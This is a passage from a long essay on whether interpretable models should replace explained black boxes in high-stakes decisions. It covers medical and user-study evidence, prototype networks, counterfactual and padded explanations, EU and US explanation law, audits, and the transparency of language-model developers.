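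Their theory also implies that additive curves cannot show interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The black boxes' remaining advantage comes from these interactions, so a bank that keeps the black box for its extra accuracy gives applicants an explanation that omits the source of that accuracy. In the loan example, only the interaction distinguishes "and" from "or", and the applicant needed to know which one applied before deciding whether to pay off the debt.

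## Do people understand interpretable models better?

A readable model needs no separate explanation, but Rudin also assumes that reading it helps the people it affects and the staff who must decide when to overrule it. Researchers can test this assumption in experiments with people, and the results depend a great deal on what "interpretable" means and who is reading the model.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

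Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation to reach the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always settles on a single solution.

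A linear model with thousands of features keeps algorithmic transparency, but nobody could work through it by hand. It may not be decomposable either, because designers often have to build complicated features to match a neural network, such as the logarithm of a patient's average heart rate over six hours divided by the average for their age. The neural network usually works on raw data, so its inputs are at least meaningful. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, and a small neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules.

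Even a simple weight can mislead. In one of his examples, a model's weight for flu vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, vaccination could look dangerous because the people most at risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated.

None of this refutes Rudin, who limits the size of her models and doesn't call every linear model interpretable. It also helps explain why people can want different things from a model. Rodríguez needed a simulatable model to recalculate his parole score. The engineers in New York needed a decomposable one, since they spotted the problem with neutral cables without calculating anything. Algorithmic transparency mainly helps developers who have to retrain a model on new data. Researchers still use these distinctions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026),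 for instance, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a readable model preventing harm comes from a mid-1990s US project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

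The project also tried a less accurate method that produced if-then rules. One night it produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying, as Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. When the team asked the doctors about this at the next meeting, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real and attributed it to the intensive care that asthmatic patients received. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

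The team assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk, which would make it unsafe for deciding whom to send home. They could have fixed this, such as by removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

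Anyone can test a black box for a fault they have thought of, for example by adding asthma to a patient's record and running the model again. With a readable model, people can also find faults they would never have thought to test for, which is a strong reason to prefer one.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model had a graph for each of 46 features and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or boosted trees (0.849). Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment. Nobody on the 1990s project had recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, even though it had readable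 models. People can find a fault like this in a graph only if they look at the graph and know enough about the subject to be surprised by it.

The graphs also exposed problems in the data. The heart rate graph showed almost no change in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had entered zero for 91% of patients, apparently whenever their heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

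An expert can repair such a model without retraining it. Each graph averages zero over all patients, so deleting the asthma graph removes asthma's effect without changing the average score. The expert could also redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

But experts can read too much into a graph. A doctor who finds a plausible explanation for every bump will probably believe some false ones. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor. They also warn that such details could come from overfitting or from correlations with other features.

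The same researchers built a model with more than 4,000 graphs and heat maps to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It is decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. To make it usable, they sorted the graphs by how much each one added to a patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four graphs were all based on counts of previous hospital stays. A doctor can check those four quickly, but would have to trust that nothing important is wrong with the thousands of others.

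### Predicting what a model will do

The pneumonia case shows what experts can find when they study a model carefully. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on ordinary users, with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see its formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them.

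In the first experiment, the researchers asked people to guess what the model would predict for ten ordinary apartments. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. This supports Rudin's preference for models with few features and Lipton's view that a linear model isn't automatically easy to follow.

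Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, did not find that people understood readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group's models predicted whether a student would fail, and the property group's models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. They had to guess a model's output for one case and name its most important feature for another. Overall, people did not do significantly better with the readable models on either task, and they found those models more confusing.

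The study's design made the black box unusually easy to understand. Everyone saw a list of features, with the more important ones in darker colours, so people with the random forest could name the most important feature by finding the darkest row. People with a decision tree had the same list plus a diagram that could mislead them. Many chose the feature at the top or bottom of the tree, although the instructions explained how important each feature was. Participants also spent less than eleven minutes on the survey on average, which is very little time to learn to use two models.

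Bell and colleagues compare a black box to a television, which people can use without knowing how it makes a picture. The comparison fits many everyday uses, but a viewer can see at once when the picture is wrong. A teacher who receives a wrong prediction about a student may not find out until the end of the year.

People may read models better after some instruction. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people learned to read the graphs of an additive model in which a feature's effect can depend on other features. They then answered 83.2% of the practice questions correctly. The participants ranged from novices to experts, and the practice model was artificial, so the result shows only that people can learn to read such graphs.

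### Knowing when to overrule a model

The apartment experiments provide little evidence that people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can read it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people in every group would have made better estimates by copying the model.

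The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how many bedrooms there are. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

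The effect disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to that half. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less.

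Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overwhelmed people with information. "Overwhelmed" seems too strong for the fourth experiment, which used only formulas with two features. Perhaps the formula merely drew people's attention away from the apartment. Either way, an organisation can easily remedy the problem by asking staff to judge each case before they see the model, or by warning them when a case is unusual.

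These experiments tested the effect of secrecy, not complexity, because the "black box" was a simple formula that the researchers had hidden. They did not compare a short formula with a neural network, so they provide less evidence about complex models than they seem to. The researchers themselves benefited from being able to read the formula. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartment it overpriced. They were looking for a fault before anyone used the model, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

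Making a model readable may not make people more willing to use it, either. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a city would rent out at a given time. They could get help from an additive model whose average error was about 80 bicycles. Half of the participants saw the model's graphs, which showed the effects of factors such as weather and time of day. Seeing the graphs did not significantly increase the share who chose to use the model, but being able to adjust its predictions did.

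People did better when they had practice and knew that the model was flawed. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data. It predicted, for example, that rentals would rise in strong winds. The 42 participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and learned the true answer after each one. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to identify the ranges where the model was wrong, they answered correctly about a third of the time, twice as often as they would have by guessing.

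This result is more encouraging for Rudin, but everyone in the study could see the graphs. Without a comparison group that couldn't, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading the model. Some of it surely came from practice, and some from already knowing that people avoid cycling in strong winds.

### What to do after a refusal

Loan applicants want to know why the bank refused them and what they could change, but they don't need to catch every mistake in its model. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared a points table with explanations of a black box for this purpose.

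He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter got no explanation, and another quarter saw the points table that had made the decision. For the other two groups, a small neural network had made the decision. One group saw a Shapley value for each of the six facts about the applicant, and the other saw counterfactuals, which stated how much the loan amount or duration would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. The two models were about equally accurate.

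Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two.

| **Topic** | **No explanation** | **Points table** | **Shapley values** | **Counterfactuals** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted for or against them | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the application | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| How other changes would affect the result | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

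The Shapley values helped people see which facts had counted against them, but not what to do about it. People who saw them felt more able to change their application than people without an explanation, but they were hardly better at doing so. This fits the mathematical results of Bilodeau and colleagues, since a feature's score doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed.

The right changes were also hard to guess. One correct answer was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500, because the larger loan scored better in the model. People could find this in the points table, but someone relying on common sense might have asked for less.

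Counterfactuals were useful for the two facts they covered, but on the third topic, people who saw them did worse than people with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else, and warns that companies could use them to withhold information.

This is the best experimental evidence for Rudin's position, because it compares a readable model with actual explanations of a neural network. It covers only one imaginary refusal, and participants could look up most of the answers in the points table. But a real applicant would want to do the same, so the test seems fair. A table with 60 facts might have helped participants much less.

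### Do similar pictures look similar?

For photographs, Rudin's best-known interpretable model is the kind that identifies birds by matching parts of pictures, called a prototype network. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary neural-network layers divide the photograph into a grid of patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers.
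2. The network compares these lists with its prototypes, typically ten for each species. A prototype is also a list of numbers, and training sets it equal to the list for a patch of a real training photograph, so that people can see what it stands for.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch and turns the squared distance *d*² between the two lists into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
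4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

Suppose the head of a new bird is at a squared distance of 0.1 from one prototype of a sparrow, and its wing is at a squared distance of 1 from another. The similarity scores are about 2.4 and 0.7. If both weights are 1, the two matches add 3.1 to that sparrow's total.

The final step is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but the whole network is not, because the distances depend on the first step, which is as hard to follow as in any other neural network.

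The network's measure of similarity may also differ from people's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). After they made barely visible changes to a photograph, a network matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly. Ordinary image compression could also distort the similarity scores. The network did base its decision on these matches, so its explanation was faithful, but a person looking at the two patches would not be able to tell why they matched.

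Kim, Meister and colleagues found a similar gap in *HIVE* (2022), a study of nearly 1,000 participants that tested four ways to explain image models. People's judgements of similarity often differed from the similarity scores computed by prototype networks. The explanations also tended to make people trust wrong predictions.

Rudin's group has since made it easier to remove bad prototypes. Previously, developers who found one had to retrain the network, which was slow and might not solve the problem. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly, Guo and colleagues compute many equally good ways of weighting the prototypes. When a user rejects a prototype, the software looks for a set of weights that is still accurate without it. The researchers used the method to remove an artificial bias from a bird model and to correct a model for identifying skin cancer.

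This lets a doctor reject a prototype that shows, for instance, a ruler next to a mole instead of the mole. It doesn't fully answer Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, because the network still measures similarity in the same way, so a prototype that shows a sensible patch of skin can still match the wrong part of the next photograph.

### Who benefits from reading a model

Interpretable models have most clearly helped people who knew the subject and were looking for faults, like the doctors who explained the asthma rule. Expertise also seems to affect how people use a model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes how 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system that displayed the reasons for its risk predictions. Junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis, while experts looked for flaws in its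 logic. The study was small, and the system also included recommendations from a language model, so the results may not apply to a simple points table.

People subject to a decision can benefit without any expertise if the model is short enough to look things up in. That requires the organisation to use the readable model for their case, and some organisations might use it only for part of their cases. A hybrid model applies simple rules where they work well and sends everyone else to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example built from the COMPAS data:

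- If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no arrest.
- Otherwise, use a random forest.

Nobody under 24 would get a readable decision. Black defendants in the Broward County data tend to be younger, so the random forest might also handle more of their cases. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest shares of readable decisions across groups. If the rules cover 80% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 30 percentage points. They found substantial gaps in hybrid models that relied heavily on both parts. Limiting the gap during training reduced it with little loss of accuracy.

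The evidence that interpretable models help is weakest for people who use a model to decide one case after another, such as loan officers and judges. Most of the experiments tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks, so professionals with more training might do better. But seeing a model's formula did not by itself help people catch large errors, and sometimes it made them worse at catching them. A bank that accepts a less accurate model because it expects its staff to correct the mistakes should first check that they do.

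## Can a decision be explained while the model stays secret?

A competitor can copy any model short enough for a loan applicant to read. Rudin points out that this gives the owner of a secret model a reason to make it complicated. Secrecy can therefore lead to complexity, and a company may use a neural network even when a simpler model would work.

### Why secrecy rewards complexity

The arrest-risk table shows how little work copying can take. Suppose its owner kept the table secret but let customers look up the risk of anyone they described. A rival who knew the five conditions could look up a 30-year-old with no prior arrests, then five more invented people who bring in the conditions one at a time. The six answers would reveal every point in the table. A rival who didn't know the age limits would need a few more lookups.

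Each answer from a neural network reveals much less about the model than an answer from a simpler model would, but complexity only slows copying. A rival who collects enough answers can train a new model on them, an attack that security researchers call model extraction. The copy can make nearly the same predictions with a completely different formula.

Rudin describes an incentive but doesn't show how many companies act on it. COMPAS and the first version of Epic's sepsis model both appear to be weighted sums, so their owners seem to have relied on secrecy alone. The incentive is probably stronger where strangers can get scores easily, as on a website that offers instant loan decisions.

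### What would have changed the decision

One way to inform people without publishing the model is to tell them what would have changed the result, for example that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Software searches for an altered record *x*′ that gets the other decision while staying as close as possible to the real record *x*. One measure of distance they suggest is

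$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale.

Suppose the typical variation is $4,000 for debt and $250 for weekly pay. If an applicant could have qualified with either $1,000 less debt or $100 more pay a week, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 0.25 and 0.4, so the software reports the debt, which has the smaller distance. The bank only has to run its model on altered records, so the method works equally well for a secret points table and a neural network.

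Rudin objects that the smallest change to an application may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make. An applicant who is about to get a raise would rather hear about a change in income. To find the easiest change, the bank would have to know how hard each one would be for that person. This is difficult to find out and may change as the applicant tries. For example, someone might set out to earn more and find it harder than they expected.

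This is a good objection to a bank that offers one counterfactual as advice. It matters less to an applicant who thinks the bank has the wrong figure for their debt and wants it to correct the figure and run the model again, whatever the size of the correction. Banks could handle both cases by letting applicants choose which changes to test, since applicants know their own circumstances. A few tests per person would reveal little about the model, although a rival could run many tests by posing as many different applicants.

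### One rule from a longer list

A bank can also give a refused applicant part of the model itself. Rudin's example is a rule set, a collection of rules in which any one is enough for a refusal. The bank refuses a loan if the applicant has:

- a credit history that is too short and at least one past account that went bad;
- at least four past accounts that went bad; or
- at least one recent overdue payment and a high percentage of accounts with overdue payments.

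An applicant with a recent overdue payment and a high percentage of overdue accounts needs to see only the last rule. That rule fully explains the refusal, because nothing else in the record could have changed the outcome. The rest of the model can stay hidden, even if it has hundreds of rules. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the rule is part of the calculation that produced the decision.

But a complete reason for a refusal doesn't necessarily tell the applicant everything they must change to get a loan. If the same applicant also has five bad accounts, the bank will still refuse them after they deal with the overdue payments. The bank can explain the refusal with just one rule, but a counterfactual would have to describe changes that get the applicant past every rule that applies to them.

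Each rule also reveals more to a rival than a counterfactual does. The second rule, for example, shows what the model does with everyone who has at least four bad accounts, while a counterfactual shows what it would do with one altered record.

### Interpretable but not transparent

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to limit that leak. They worry that companies will keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations if readable models are too easy to steal. Their method, Faithful Defense, takes the rule behind a refusal and adds other conditions that the applicant also meets.

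Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. The bank can tell a refused 19-year-old that the reason was "income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, so Zhong and colleagues count the explanation as faithful. But a rival can't tell from it whether the model also refuses people over 20 with the same income.

The software chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people as possible:

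$$\min_{\text{extra}} \ \text{support}(\text{rule} + \text{extra}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{extra}| \le l$$

Support is the number of people in the company's data who fit the whole explanation, and *l* is the largest number of conditions the software may add. If 200 past applicants had an income under $5,000, 30 of them were aged 20 or under, and 12 of those 30 rented their homes, then adding the conditions for age and renting cuts the support from 200 to 12.

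Finding the best combination can take a long time, so the fast version adds one condition at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining people. In theory it excludes at least 63% as many people as the best combination would. It usually takes less than a tenth of a second. When a new applicant fits an explanation the bank has already given someone else, the software reuses it, because a repeat reveals nothing new.

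Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 people. They trained a rule set on each, then simulated a rival who could submit 2,000 made-up applications and train a copy on the answers. The rival either chose applications at random from outside the areas that earlier explanations had covered, used an algorithm to search for informative cases, or moved one fact just past a limit in an earlier explanation. The bank added up to three conditions to each explanation.

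On all three datasets, the padded explanations revealed fewer people's results than the bare rules or rules with random padding did. On the two larger datasets, the rival's copies were also usually less accurate. Sometimes the copies were hardly better than if the bank had given no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset, whose test set had only 96 people.

The team also compared the method with LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. When they used LIME's explanations to predict refusals on the three datasets, they wrongly predicted refusal for 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% of the people whom the model would have approved. The figure for Faithful Defense was zero on all three, because anyone who fits a padded explanation must also fit the rule inside it.

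But Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model less well than LIME, because its explanations were faithful and the rival could rely on them and build them directly into the copy. When the rival changed one fact at a time, Faithful Defense did as well as LIME or better for the first 1,000 applications, then sometimes fell slightly behind.

### What padding hides from the applicant

The 19-year-old might reasonably wait until 21 and reapply, but the bank would refuse them again because their age didn't affect the decision. Zhong and colleagues answer that the bank could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20 without changing any decision, then quoted the one that applied. They are right that the decisions would be the same, but people take a reason to be something that made a difference, and age made no difference here.

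The padding also hinders the applicant more than the rival. A rival with 2,000 applications can change the age, see that the answer is still a refusal, and cross age off the list. The applicant can't run this test because they have only one record to submit.

Zhong and colleagues accept that their method doesn't tell people how to get a different decision. They argue that many facts in a credit history can't be changed, that banks don't know how hard a change would be for the applicant, and that useful advice would reveal which features the model uses. They also accept that no method can keep the model secret from a rival who can make enough queries. Because the bank may give only one of several reasons, they say it should warn the applicant that there may be others.

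Rudin had earlier suggested paying developers to release their models to the public. The 2025 paper accepts that companies will keep their models secret, and tries to make interpretable models safe for those companies to use. A model behind Faithful Defense is still a black box by Rudin's earlier definition because it is proprietary.

Rudin has not changed her mind about post-hoc explanations. Zhong and colleagues still call them unsuitable for high-stakes decisions and insist that a reason must come from the model that made the decision. The bank's own staff can read the whole rule set, so they can find faults in it and take account of facts it leaves out. The model must be simple for them to do this, but it can stay secret. On the credit data, the rule sets were about as accurate as boosted trees, with accuracies of 71.3%, 75.5% and 84.4% compared with 73.0%, 75.5% and 83.3%.

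With a padded explanation, Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with a mistake on his COMPAS form, could have checked each fact listed. But if the mistaken answer was among them, he still wouldn't have known whether it was part of the rule or part of the padding, and so whether correcting it could help him.

### The European right to an explanation

The most important court ruling on this conflict arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

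An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but CK still didn't get a satisfactory explanation. The company had told her it gave certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said she needed the formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

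The Vienna court asked for guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, even if the model is complex.

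The judges did not require the company to give CK its formula. They held that a complex formula alone would not be enough, because it would not be a clear explanation. They suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

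Rudin had complained that European law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be faithful. The words "actually applied" largely settle that, because a post-hoc explanation that named the wrong features would not describe what the company did. But the ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, and a company with a neural network could probably comply by running the network on altered records.

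Padded explanations look harder to defend. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Someone who reads "income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under" can't tell whether the company used their age. Zhong and colleagues argue that the law requires explanations, not advice on how to get a different result. That may still be true, but Faithful Defense withholds the kind of information that the judges gave as an example of a good explanation.

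### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when an employee makes the final decision. It also covers credit decisions, because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes.

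Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its usefulness so far is doubtful. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, which delayed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It did not change Article 86, but for the group of systems that includes credit scoring, it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until then, a bank could argue that it legally has no high-risk system and so owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

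Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never have to explain its decisions under the Act. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates, so it remains the safer basis for a claim if the decision was fully automated.

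### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal ones. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

In 2022 Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that lenders keep this duty even if they use an algorithm too complex for them to understand. Zhong and colleagues conclude that explanations must be completely faithful to satisfy the law. The official commentary on Regulation B supports them in part, because a lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored. This rule is also a problem for their own method, because adding age to the explanation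 would seem to break it if the lender's model doesn't score age.

In other ways the American rule requires less than a rule set can provide. According to the commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant can use such a notice to check for a wrong entry but can't work out how close they came to approval, and a competitor would learn hardly anything about the model from it.

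### When the company chooses the explanation

All these explanations come from the organisation that made the decision, which may not want the applicant to challenge it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting the law's aims. Different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision, and often nobody can tell which is right. A company can therefore pick the one that suits it without saying anything plainly false.

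Suppose a bank's model relies on people's postcodes, which may stand in for race. The bank has five explanation methods, each with an 80% chance of revealing that reliance. If a regulator picked the method, there would be a 20% chance that the explanation left out postcodes. If the bank tries all five and shows the most flattering explanation, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the methods fail independently.

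A regulator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank uses postcodes should lower that to 17% after a clean result from a method the regulator picked, but only to 40% after a clean result that the bank picked. (This assumes that a bank that doesn't use postcodes always gets a clean result.) Even an identical explanation is much weaker evidence when the bank chose it.

A bank can also mislead with counterfactuals by choosing which ones to report. If either a lower debt or a different postcode would have reversed a refusal, the bank can mention only the debt. If an applicant matches several rules in a rule set, the bank can quote the least embarrassing one. But these statements are easier to disprove than a ranking of important features. A single approved applicant who fits the quoted rule shows that the rule is false, and the bank can't blame the explanation method.

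A regulator could narrow the bank's choice by fixing the method and settings in advance, or by requiring the bank to list every rule that applied. That may not be enough. In CK's case, neither CK nor the Vienna court could check the precise-sounding claim of "equal weighting" without information that the company refused to give.

### Confidential audit

An auditor allowed to see the model but not publish it could have checked the claim about equal weighting. Under the ruling in CK's case, the court or authority likewise sees the secret, even if the applicant doesn't. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to professional secrecy. That duty protects a company from rivals much as a protective order does in an American lawsuit.

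The AI Omnibus gave similar powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its AI systems and appoint independent auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office's remit includes systems on very large online platforms, and systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. National authorities would usually oversee an ordinary bank's credit model. Several EU countries had not yet appointed theirs under the AI Act when the forum described the new timeline.

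Auditors can learn things that no explanation of a single decision would reveal. They can compare error rates between groups, look for features that stand in for race, and check whether the company's explanations are true. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen explanations against the model and finds no false ones, the share of false explanations is probably below 1%. With access to the training data, the auditor could also find out whether an interpretable model would be just as accurate.

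An auditor can read all of a simple model and might notice something as odd as the neutral cables in the New York manhole model. With a large neural network, the auditor can run as many cases as time allows but still can't read the reasons for the network's decisions.

An audit also can't replace an explanation to the person affected. An auditor who checks thousands of records won't know that one answer on Rodríguez's form was wrong, because only someone familiar with his life could see that. The applicant must trust the auditor too, which is harder if the company chose and paid them. An authority could combine the two by letting applicants ask the company what the decision would have been with a fact corrected, and then testing a sample of the company's answers against the model.

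## Does the argument apply to large language models?

The models in Rudin's main examples turn a short record into one number, such as a risk of re-arrest. A large language model turns text into more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before it picks each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Large language models are usually both secret and complex. In late 2026 two leading developers gave a few outsiders access to information they keep secret, but the models are still complex.

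### What developers keep secret

The owner of a closed model keeps its parameters, or weights, on its own computers, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A developer can also keep the training data secret. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and some companies show users only a summary of it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down 17 points from the previous year. Part of the drop may be because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. But Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero even for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, including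 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The scores are a year old, and both companies have since replaced those models.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't end secrecy. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones for transparency in every area, yet DeepSeek got only 32 and Alibaba 26. Anyone can run their models, but outsiders know little about what went into them. Developers across the industry disclose little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its data. OpenAI had named only broad sources: the public internet, partner organisations, and its users, trainers and researchers.

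Access to training data matters because many of the faults in the earlier examples came from the data. Engineers in New York could explain the neutral cables, and doctors could explain the asthma rule, because they knew how the records had come about. An outsider who suspects a similar fault in a language model usually can't look at the text it learned from.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six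 METR staff had started working inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

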